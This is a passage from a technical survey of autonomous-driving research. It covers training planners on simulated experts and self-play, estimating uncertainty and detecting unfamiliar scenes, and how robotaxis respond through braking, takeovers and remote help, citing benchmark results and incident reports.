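| NAVSIM, second version | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 (planner with exact positions) |
| Waymo's rare scenes | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human drivers) |

The labels closed 11%, 13% and 42% of the gap to the reference on the three tests. The 42% overstates the improvement, because even a network without cameras scores 7.31 on that test. The gains are modest but appear on every test, and each is an average over three trained models.

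Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not study joint training of planning, where the policy would learn from both human paths and the simulated expert's paths. Repeating the training with m set to 1 for every frame would have shown whether the expert's driving style does any harm.

### How SimScale adds actions that nobody drove

*SimScale* (November 2025) trains on a program's actions, but in reconstructions of real streets instead of CARLA. It starts from the roughly 100,000 human-driven scenes in NAVSIM's training set and produces new examples in five steps.

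1. A program sends the car off the recorded path for four seconds, along one of 16,384 typical human paths. The car ends up within 20 metres of the human driver's position along the road and 2 metres to the side, and its heading differs by at most 20 degrees.
2. A pseudo-expert supplies a path for the next four seconds, starting from this displaced position. In both steps, the other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule, so they react to the car.
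3. A filter discards the example unless the pseudo-expert's path passes every check in EPDMS, NAVSIM's rule-based score. For progress, it only has to score more than 0.5.
4. A neural reconstruction of the street renders what the cameras would have shown.
5. The planner trains on a random mixture of the human and the simulated examples.

The SimScale team compared two pseudo-experts. The recovery-based one brings the car back to where the human driver was at the end of the eight seconds. It describes each of about 103,000 recorded human paths a by six numbers m(a): the velocity in two directions and the heading at the start, and the position and heading at the end. It then picks the path that minimises

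‖m(a) − m_r‖₁,

where m_r holds the six numbers that this car needs. If the car is 1 metre too far left and the human driver was 40 metres further on, the search looks for a human path that covers 40 metres and ends 1 metre to the right. That path usually comes from a different street, so it may run into a cyclist in this one, and the filter has to remove such cases.

The planner-based pseudo-expert is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did very well on nuPlan. It gets the exact positions of all road users and chooses the best of its options by its own rules, without trying to return to the human path. More of its paths passed the filter than the recovery-based expert's, so five rounds of sampling produced 237,000 examples, compared with 147,000. If training draws evenly from the whole collection, PDM-Closed supplies 70% of the actions that the planner being trained learns from.

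### What co-training gained

The team trained three kinds of planner. LTF outputs a single path, and DiffusionDrive generates paths by removing noise. GTRS-Dense scores thousands of ready-made paths and picks one. This means it can also learn from simulated scenes using the EPDMS scores of those paths, without a pseudo-expert's action. The table gives scores on navhard, NAVSIM's two-stage test of difficult scenes.

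| Planner | Human data only | With recovery-based expert | With PDM-Closed | With scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 | – |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller network | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger network | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

The largest gain was 8.6 points, for the smaller GTRS-Dense trained with scores only. *SimScale* reports both 46.9 and 45.9 for what appears to be the same run. The lower figure would reduce the gain to 7.6 points and put this version just behind the one with PDM-Closed. On navtest, a much larger set of more varied scenes, the largest gain was 2.9 points, for LTF.

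Navhard suits this kind of training because its second stage also combines displaced positions with rendered images, and the gains were mostly larger in that stage. But the best versions also improved by 0.8 to 5.3 points in the first stage, which uses real images, and navtest contains no rendered images. The planners must therefore have learned more than how to handle rendered scenes.

### Why the less human-like expert scored higher

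Planners trained with PDM-Closed scored higher than those trained with the recovery-based expert in all four comparisons on navhard and in three of four on navtest, where the other was a tie. SimScale concludes that a pseudo-expert should explore, because one that always steers back to the human path adds little variety. PDM-Closed also supplied more examples, but quantity alone probably does not explain the difference, because scores with the recovery-based expert levelled off earlier as the data grew.

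The test may favour PDM-Closed, which chooses its paths with a formula much like the one used to compute NAVSIM's score. It gets the maximum progress score on navhard, where progress is measured against a rule-based planner. The traffic in the test also follows the same kind of rule as the traffic in the training scenes. A planner could therefore score higher by learning to drive like PDM-Closed, whether or not that is good driving.

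The parts of the score allow a rough check. PDM-Closed follows the lane centre, and in the second stage every planner trained on its paths kept to the lane better than the same planner trained on the recovery-based expert's, by 0.8 to 7 points. But lane keeping has a weight of only 2 in 16, so a 7-point gain in it adds less than 1 point to the total. DiffusionDrive and both versions of GTRS-Dense also left the road less often when trained on PDM-Closed's paths, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, which is better driving by almost any standard.

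LTF does not fit this pattern. With PDM-Closed instead of the recovery-based expert, it made more progress in the second stage (93 compared with 77), but it caused more collisions and left the road more often. Its score for that stage was lower, and its overall score was higher only because of the first stage.

The planners may also have copied a flaw in PDM-Closed's driving. One part of the score measures whether consecutive plans have similar accelerations, and PDM-Closed itself gets only 25 out of 100 for this in the second stage. DiffusionDrive's result fell from 73 with human data alone to 32 with PDM-Closed. It fell to 47 with the recovery-based expert, so PDM-Closed's style explains only part of the drop. On navtest the same measure barely changed. The drop is the closest evidence in these experiments of the style mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it appears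 mostly when the car is already off its usual path.

PDM-Closed is therefore probably the better teacher for planners that can represent several choices. However, its lead of 1.3 to 3.1 points partly reflects the rules it shares with EPDMS, the metric that both of *SimScale*'s benchmarks use. Human ratings, or a closed-loop test with different criteria, could show how much of the lead comes from those shared rules.

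The results for GTRS-Dense suggest that a planner can do without a simulated expert's paths if it learns from human paths on real scenes. Removing the human paths from training on real scenes, leaving only the scores, lowered the larger network's test score from 41.9 to 38.8. Removing PDM-Closed's paths from the simulated scenes, while keeping the human paths on real scenes, slightly improved it. Human driving guided the training, and the simulator mainly had to supply new situations and a way to score the planner's options. However, training and testing again used the same score.

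### How far more simulation helps

The team also kept the human data fixed and added the simulated examples in rounds. They fitted the navhard scores with

S(N) = a · log²N + b · log N + c,

where N is the total number of examples. If a is close to zero, each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. If a is negative, the gains shrink and can eventually reverse.

With PDM-Closed's paths, DiffusionDrive improved almost in a straight line on this scale. LTF stopped improving when there were as many simulated examples as real ones, and then got worse. SimScale attributes this to LTF averaging the increasingly varied paths for the same street, while a diffusion planner can keep them separate. But the two planners also differ in design, which may explain some of the gap. A curve with three free parameters also easily fits six or fewer data sizes, so it is not a reliable basis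 for predicting the effect of ten times more simulation.

Adding simulated examples to 10,000 human scenes raised the scores of the two GTRS-Dense networks by 22% and 12%, and the relative gains stayed similar as the human data grew to 100,000 scenes. More realistic images helped a little, with better reconstructions raising scores by 0.1 to 1.6 points over poorer ones in matched comparisons.

### Learning to drive from copies

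In self-play, every car in the simulator runs the same policy, which learns by trial and error, so the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. They report the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, although the policy never trained on human data. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reacting traffic, it scores 93.8, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed.

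In simulation, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) puts the distance at more than 3 million kilometres per collision or departure from the road. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and, by another count, one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. These figures do not show that the policy is safer than human drivers, because it drove among copies of itself, which all drive the same way, and did not have to cope with real cameras or brakes.

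Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −1. Copies of a policy earn the same reward whether they all keep left or all keep right. A policy that has learned to keep left can therefore drive among its copies without colliding, but it can collide with human drivers in Boston, who keep right.

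GIGAFLOW's developers guided the policy towards human conventions by varying the simulation and through a reward with nine separately tuned terms. Human knowledge enters training through the engineers' idea of good driving, and this is hard to get right. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the method for use in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match GIGAFLOW's performance, and the study examines where they drive differently from people.

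Maps also record some driving conventions. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trained a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps without any recorded traffic, starting positions or destinations. A later version, *TerraTransfer++* (2026), places each car on a lane and gives it goals 20 to 100 metres further along the lane network. A car that follows these goals learns which side to drive on, because the people who drew the map recorded the direction of each lane. It won't learn from the map how long to wait for a hesitant driver at a junction.

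All these policies receive exact positions, so a real car needs a version that works from cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes how to train one with DAgger in simulation, using the self-play policy as the expert and a camera-based policy as the student. A lightweight adaptation then prepares the student for real images.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

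Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced the tuned reward terms with a small human example. Their reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first trained a policy τ by behaviour cloning on as little as 30 minutes of driving. They then froze it and trained the main policy π by self-play to minimise

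L_RL + λ · E_o[ D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o)) ].

The first term is the reinforcement-learning loss. The second, weighted by λ, measures how far π departs from the cloned policy.

Suppose τ passes the cyclist with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. If π does the same, the second term is 0. If π passes 95% of the time, it is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.05) ≈ 0.56,

and at 99.9% it is about 2.1. The penalty grows without limit as π gives up something people do, so the policy has a reason to keep waiting sometimes even if passing is faster. The observations o come from the policy's own driving, so the comparison continues after the car has drifted. The cloned policy is a poor guide there, having learned from about 200 short scenes, but the reward can correct it.

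The main policy trained on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The team tested it on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes in which all other road users followed their recorded paths. SMART is a large model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving and then refined in closed loop.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
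|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding half an hour of human driving to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours brought no further improvement. But the car left the road more often, so the share of drives that went entirely well hardly changed. The policy was still clearly safer for other road users, because its collisions were fewer and less severe. With self-play alone, about 50 of 213 at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one in 62 with human data.

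The new policy also drove more like people. Self-play alone rewards arriving early, and it produced cars that rushed and squeezed through narrow gaps. They finished their drives in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for cars also trained on human data. Adding human data reduced the average distance from the recorded driver's position from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres to the side. The score on a standard measure of realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART was more realistic, at 0.755, but caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

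The 30 minutes of driving come only from Waymo's recording cars, not from the traffic around them. Cornelisse and colleagues chose these cars' paths for their quality and treat them as human driving, but Waymo's cars can also drive themselves, so software may have done some of the driving. Either way, a few careful vehicles cannot represent the full range of drivers. The policy can learn from their driving to leave a gap and yield, which may be all it needs from people if it learns the rest by practice.

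### A teacher that never copies a human path

A team at the carmaker Xiaomi went back to training without human paths in *DriveZero* (2026), published in September. Their teacher, DriveRL, learns by reinforcement learning from exact positions in nearly 200,000 simulated scenes at once. Training took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors and, if every scene ran to full length, covered about 330 years of driving. Apart from penalties for serious failures and a bonus for reaching the goal, each step earns

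(1/110) · q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆,

where the six factors, each between 0 and 1, rate safety, compliance with the rules and comfort, and 110 is the number of steps in a drive. Because they multiply, the teacher cannot make up for poor safety with a smooth ride. Six ratings of 0.9 give 0.53, and a single zero cancels the rest.

"Without human demonstrations" means something different in each of these projects.

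| Policy | Starting positions | Goals | Other vehicles in training | Human paths to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher in *TerraTransfer* | Generated on mapped lanes | Generated on mapped lanes | Copies of the policy | None |
| Self-play with human data | Waymo logs | Waymo logs | Copies of the policy | 30 minutes or more |
| DriveRL, as tested on nuPlan | nuPlan logs | Where the human driver went next | Recorded or rule-based | None |

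DriveRL learns from the logs where a human driver was heading, but learns its own way of getting there. On Val14, the DriveRL teacher scored 95.2 when the other vehicles replayed the log and 94.3 when they reacted. The replayed human drivers scored 93.5 and 80.3, but only the first comparison is fair because a recording cannot react to other vehicles. Its lead in that comparison is less than 2 points, on a score whose criteria resemble the teacher's reward.

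The final planner, DriveZero, uses only cameras. For each recorded scene the teacher drives a path from the exact positions, and the student learns to produce it from the images. The student proposes 64 paths τ̂ₘ, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's path τ:

minₘ distance(τ̂ₘ, τ).

The other proposals can still represent other choices, so the planner does not have to average them. A separate part of the network learns to predict each proposal's NAVSIM score, and the car follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

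The Xiaomi team used a smaller network to test whether the teacher's paths are better training material than human ones. On the first version of NAVSIM, the student scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the team also gave the teacher other goals in the same scene, such as a different turn, and trained on those paths as well. The teacher's paths were thus no better for training than human ones on the routes people had driven. The teacher helped because it could also produce paths for routes nobody had taken, which driving logs don't contain.

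Even these small differences are weak evidence about driving style, because the scores depend so much on the part that picks the path. The student trained on human paths scored 92.0 for progress, while the human drivers scored 87.5. The student apparently chose its faster proposals because the benchmark rewards them.

The full-size planner scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers. The team then added the 237,000 scenes that SimScale had built with PDM-Closed, but replaced PDM-Closed's paths with the teacher's. The planner's score rose to 95.3. It also rose from 51.5 to 57.1 on navhard, and from 39.4 to 46.6 out of 100 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed streets that the planner had not trained on. So SimScale's scenes also help with a different expert and on a different kind of test. Two of DriveZero's contributors also worked on SimScale, so an outside team has yet to confirm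 this.

### What other drivers expect

*SPACeR* (2025), another method that anchors self-play to a model of human driving, warns that policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. A driver pulling out of a side street relies on the approaching car to do roughly what a person would. If the car speeds up into a gap a person would have left open, the other driver has to brake, even when the car's plan was free of collisions.

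The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human driver hesitates or stays put on a clear road while DriveZero moves off. They present this as an improvement, and it may often be one, but the driver could have been waving someone across or waiting for a cyclist who looked unsure. NAVSIM's replayed road users don't react to the planner, so it gets credit for progress whether or not the driver had a reason to wait.

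Tests with replayed traffic can also mislead in the other direction. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play training raised collisions that were not the car's fault from 0.6% to 1.3% of scenes. The more human-like car drove more slowly, so in many of these cases recorded vehicles probably hit it from behind. Policies trained against recorded traffic had the fewest at-fault collisions in these tests, 0.2 to 0.3%, but did worse among cars that react, possibly because they had learned that other vehicles never give way.

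nuPlan's reacting vehicles aren't much better as stand-ins for people, since they never take offence or misread a signal. When the Xiaomi team let copies of DriveRL drive some of the surrounding vehicles in training, the nuPlan score barely improved, and they blame the rule-based traffic in the test. They still chose self-play for the version they put on real cars, because they expect it to prepare the policy better for real drivers.

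That version has driven a small fleet in real traffic, including a crowded city road. It used positions from the cars' own detection systems instead of the camera-only planner. The team released a video but no count of interventions or of times other drivers had to brake, so it is unclear how well people could anticipate the cars.

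## Detecting unfamiliar situations on the road and responding to them

The car will eventually encounter something its training did not cover, whatever mixture of simulated and human driving its policy learned from. A policy that outputs only a steering angle and a speed gives no sign that this has happened. Engineers can make it estimate its uncertainty too, but they then need to know where the uncertainty comes from.

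### Missing data and differing drivers

A policy can be uncertain about what to do behind a cyclist because its data contain hardly any cyclists, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or because the drivers in its data acted differently, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. More recordings reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, since a million more drivers may still split 60 to 40 between passing and waiting.

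Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, trained a network to output a variance σ² along with each action μ. For a recorded action a, the loss is

(a − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ².

A large σ² reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. Tai and colleagues show that when the same input appears with conflicting actions, the loss is smallest if σ² equals the average squared error. In the earlier example, 60% of drivers moved 1.5 metres to the side and 40% stayed in line. The network would output an offset of 0.9 metres with σ² = 0.54, a standard deviation of 73 centimetres. The large variance is a warning that 0.9 metres may be an average of different choices.

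But σ² is itself something the network has learned, so it can be wrong on images unlike those in training. An ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on much the same data, helps with this. The networks fit the same examples and so give similar answers near them. Further away, nothing in the data forces their answers to match. With K networks and an average prediction μ̄, the total variance is

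(1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)².

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For the familiar cyclist, every network outputs a mean offset of 0.9 metres and a variance of 0.54, so the second term is zero. If an overturned trailer blocks the lane, three networks might choose offsets of 0, 0.5 and 2.5 metres, each with a variance of 0.01. Each network alone would appear accurate to 10 centimetres, but their disagreement makes the second term 1.17.

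Disagreement between networks is good evidence that a scene is unfamiliar, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is familiar, because networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments with DAgger, the policy's uncertainty was a poorer guide to its mistakes than a direct comparison with the expert's braking.

### From a score to an alarm

An ensemble's disagreement can serve as an alarm score. Another option is to train a model to estimate how probable each observation o is under the training data, and use −log p(o) as the score. This score also rises with differences that don't matter for driving. For example, a new advertisement on the side of a bus makes an image less probable but doesn't change the right way to pass the bus.

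Either score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction takes it from scores on n familiar scenes that engineers have set aside. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scenes and α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores. If the next scene comes at random from the same source, each of the 1,000 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000.

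This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector could still miss every unfamiliar scene. It also requires the calibration scenes to be representative. At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 100 seconds on one street, and engineers can learn little from them about the next street.

### Robust Imitative Planning

An alarm alone does not tell the car what to do. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a path through them. Each network k learns a density qₖ(y|o), which measures how likely the expert would be to drive path y after observation o. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning or RIP, then searches for the path

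y* = arg max over y of [ minₖ log qₖ(y|o) + log p(g|y) ].

The first term is the lowest score that any network gives the path, so a path does well only if every network rates it as something the expert might do. The second term favours paths that end near the goal g. This table uses invented scores to show what might happen in the trailer example.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Average |
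|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −8 | −7 | −8 | −5.3 |
| Pass on the right | −9 | −1 | −6 | −9 | −5.3 |
| Slow down behind | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 |

The car would pass on the left if it used only network 1 and on the right if it used only network 2. If the goal term is similar for all three paths, the car slows down under the worst-case rule. A second version of RIP uses the average score, which leads to the same choice here but can select a path that one network scores very low. For example, a path with scores of −1, −1 and −10 has a better average than a path with three scores of −5, but a worse minimum.

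RIP's alarm is the variance of log qₖ(y*|o) across the networks, computed only for the chosen path. The variance is 0.2 for slowing down and almost 10 for passing on the left. The car can handle the trailer without raising an alarm, even though the scene is unfamiliar, because the networks give similar scores to one cautious path.

### Roundabouts, hills and odd turns

To test this, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of routes in CARLA with features that the training data lacked. All the policies learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

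| Policy | Unusual turns (70 trials) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, camera-based | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| One imitation network | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, best-case score | 69 | 75 | 6 |
| RIP, average score | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, worst-case score | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The best-case version also uses an ensemble, but it rates each path by the highest score from any network instead of the lowest. On roundabouts it succeeded in 3 of 50 trials, compared with 21 for the worst-case version. Having several networks therefore did not help by itself, and the gain came from how RIP combined their scores. The results of the average and worst-case versions are too close to rank the two on so few trials.

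Better perception would not have solved the problem, since the teacher in Learning by Cheating, which receives the simulator's exact state, succeeded in 3% of the unusual turns and none of the roundabouts. RIP still failed on most roundabouts. Its advantage is also less clear in infractions per kilometre. On roundabouts, the camera-based student committed slightly fewer infractions per kilometre than RIP, although the student rarely finished them.

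Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each one. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's density estimate for its own path was not. One network can score a path as very typical of the expert even when that path leads to a crash.

### Adapting during the drive

When the variance for the chosen path is above a threshold, an adaptive version called AdaRIP gets a path from the expert instead, follows it, and updates the networks with the new example. It succeeded more often on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks with more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and that new training can erase what the networks learned before.

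The expert that answered was the same autopilot that had supplied the original demonstrations, so the test changed the roads but not the demonstrator. If different people answered, each update could introduce a different driving style, along with the difficulties of mixed demonstrations.

Tai and colleagues adapted the images and left the policy unchanged. Their policy learned in three kinds of simulated weather and then drove in hard rain. At each step, a network translated the rainy image into several images in the style of the training weather. The policy computed an action and a variance σ² for each, and the car used the action with the lowest variance. They report that the car drove better than with earlier methods, particularly among moving traffic.

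However, low variance on a translated image does not guarantee that the translation is correct. In Bewley and colleagues' road tests, image translation turned another car into footpath. A policy that received such an image could output, with very low variance, a command to drive over what looks like a familiar footpath.

### Real shifts in city and weather

CARNOVEL's unfamiliar scenes come from a simulator. *Shifts* (2021) tests uncertainty on real recordings from self-driving vehicles in six places, including Moscow, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The task is to predict how vehicles will move over the next five seconds, given the previous five. A scene counts as familiar if its location and type of precipitation match the training data, and as shifted if either differs.

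The labels "familiar" and "shifted" describe where and when a scene took place, not how hard it is to predict. A car driving straight along an empty road in a new city counts as shifted, although any policy could predict its path. A detector can therefore score well by recognising snow or an unfamiliar street layout, even if it doesn't identify the scenes where the policy's predictions are wrong.

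*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a newer detector on this dataset. The detector computes its score from gradients, which training uses to adjust a network's parameters. The study also alters motion in another dataset, Argoverse, to create unusual behaviour. A detector of weather or location would miss this behaviour. Both *Shifts* and *Forecasting the Past* measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

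A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless on the road. Suppose the scores for familiar and shifted scenes follow normal distributions of the same width, with an AUROC of 0.95. If engineers set the threshold so that 0.1% of familiar scenes raise an alarm, the detector catches only 22% of the shifted ones.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Even 0.1% is too high a false-alarm rate for a car that checks continuously. At ten checks a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 checks, and

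36,000 × 0.001 = 36

false alarms. To reduce this to one false alarm in ten hours, the rate per check has to be 1 in 360,000. At that threshold, the detector in the example would catch only about 1% of shifted scenes.

False alarms usually come in runs, because consecutive frames are almost identical. If each run lasts one second, the 36 false alarms form 3.6 runs an hour. Because the alarms come in runs, waiting for five in a row removes few false ones. It also delays the response by half a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

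Suppose a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 100 hours and the detector always catches it. There are then 360 false alarms for each correct one, so an alarm is right about 0.3% of the time. Whether the car should respond depends on the penalty for the response. With the penalties used earlier, 1 for slowing down and 1,000 for a collision, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent a collision is above 0.1%. If an emergency stop has a penalty of 20, the chance has to be above 2%. The same alarm would therefore justify slowing down but not an emergency stop.

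Filos and colleagues set AdaRIP's threshold differently from the conformal method, choosing it so that the alarm misses no more than a fixed share of dangerous cases in a validation set. This doesn't limit false alarms, so the car might ask for help every few seconds.

### Familiar scenes where the right action has changed

All of these alarms have a more basic limit. Let A(o) be any score that depends only on the observation, and τ its threshold. If the observations stay as common as before, p′(o) = p(o), then

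P′(A(o) > τ) = P(A(o) > τ),

whatever has happened to the right action. Under a pure concept shift, the detector raises exactly as many alarms as in ordinary driving, and its AUROC is 0.5. More networks, better density estimates and conformal thresholds can't change this.

The human driver in the 2017 CARLA dataset ignored traffic lights. An ensemble trained on that driving would have many examples of red lights, and the driver went through every one. At a red light on a real street, its networks would all predict driving on, with little uncertainty of either kind.

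The same happens when a policy moves from one simulated expert to many people. If the expert always passed cyclists at 1.5 metres, each network learns a σ² close to zero. Among real drivers, 40% might wait instead of passing, but the networks' estimated uncertainty would still be almost zero, because σ² measures only how much the expert varied.

An alarm may still sound during a concept shift if the scenery changes too. A policy trained in Las Vegas may raise alarms in Singapore because the buildings and signs look different. Caution would then be appropriate, but the alarm would not indicate that traffic there keeps left. Once the policy has adapted to how the streets look, the alarm could stop even though the car is still driving on the wrong side.

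To detect a concept shift, the car needs information about actions. A system that predicts other road users' motion can get some of this information by checking its predictions a few seconds later. If drivers in a new city regularly move off sooner than predicted, the errors reveal the difference even when every scene looks familiar. But other people's driving doesn't always show what the car itself should do.

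A car can also use written rules to catch unsafe plans. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Such a check can reject a plan to run a red light whether or not the junction is familiar, but only if someone has specified the rule and the car perceives the light correctly. Waymo gives no figures for how often the system intervenes or how often it is wrong.

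### HG-DAgger and human takeovers

A person who takes the wheel also supplies information about which actions to take. *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, bases a training method on this information.

Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer badly in ordinary DAgger because the car responds to their steering only some of the time or not at all.

In HG-DAgger, the policy drives while the person watches. If the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over, bring the car back to a safe position and then return control. With g = 1 while the person is in control and g = 0 otherwise, the car's action is

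a = g · a_human + (1 − g) · a_policy.

Only the steps with g = 1 go into the new training data. Each takeover may prevent an accident, and it also adds an example of how to recover from a state that the policy reached through its own errors.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. All the methods began with 10,000 steps of human driving, followed by five rounds of about 2,000 steps each. The team then tested the methods in a real car among simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre each, the car collided once and left the road six times with behaviour cloning, and did each once with DAgger. With HG-DAgger it did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. The policy also received exact distances to the obstacles and lane edges instead of camera images.

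The takeovers also provide an alarm threshold. The policy is an ensemble, and its "doubt" is

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

where C is the covariance of the networks' steering and speed commands. If the variances are 0.3 and 0.4, the doubt is 0.5. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt whenever the person took over, and used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as the threshold. In simulation, cars that started below it had 0.6 collisions per kilometre, compared with 7.5 for those that started above it. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching to future work.

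Because the threshold is an average, some of the takeovers used to calculate it happened when doubt was lower, and an automatic alarm set at the threshold would have missed them. If people repeatedly take over where the networks agree, the data may contain too few examples of the right driving, or the people may expect something different from what the original expert did, which would be a concept shift. A nervous safety driver would produce the same pattern.

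Kelly and colleagues point out that the method needs someone who can recognise danger and react in time. People also act on things the policy cannot observe, so training on takeovers can still leave an imitation gap.

### Slowing down, handing over and calling for help

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response. It gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance, and a false alarm causes only a short delay. But it is not enough when the car should not continue at all.

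A driverless taxi has nobody to hand control to, and in other cars a handover works only if the person is ready. If they need four seconds to take in the situation, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres before they act. In HG-DAgger, the person is already watching and decides when to take over, whereas AdaRIP relies on an alarm that may come too late or not at all.

Remote help replaces the person in the car with someone at a distance, who can explain an odd scene or suggest a way out. It suits a car that has already slowed or stopped better than one about to collide. It also depends on a low false-alarm rate. At 3.6 false alarms per car per hour, a fleet of 3,000 cars would make 10,800 unnecessary calls an hour. If each call took a minute, answering them would occupy 180 people at all times.

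Fleet-wide problems are harder still, because all the cars may need help at once. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. The short delay caused by one car waiting at a dark traffic light can grow into blocked streets when many cars do the same.

Adapting the policy is too slow for an immediate danger, and it changes software that engineers have already tested. An update that teaches the car to pass a trailer may also change how it passes cyclists. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting data from takeovers, retraining centrally and testing the new policy before they send it to the cars, but then the update helps only on later drives.

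### Injuries from sudden braking

A car that stops because it is uncertain can still injure people. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the American road safety regulator NHTSA found that hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox stated in its recall that the software may have reacted too cautiously or wrongly anticipated a collision, and the company updated it.

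Sudden braking and swerving have also hurt test drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 such injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, based on workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path, so even a justified stop can cause a serious injury.

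In other cases the braking had no clear reason. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after one such event. Zoox drivers reported abrupt braking for nonexistent debris, and sudden stops when the system shut down because of an internal problem. Zoox replied that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. These reports don't include how many hard stops occurred or how many collisions those stops prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the cars brake too readily.

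Caution still seems to be a good policy overall, judging by the wider record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* finds that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always due to excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The article also cites Waymo's own estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

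How hard the car brakes matters as much as whether it brakes. From 40 km/h, braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car in 9 metres and 1.6 seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 31 metres and 5.6 seconds, which gives passengers and the driver behind much more time to react. The car can brake this gently if the alarm comes early enough.

### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

Three recalls in 2026 show how detection and response can fail separately. The companies supply the facts in the regulator's recall reports, and the field for the cause of the defect is empty in all three. The reports describe what the cars did but not what their training data contained.

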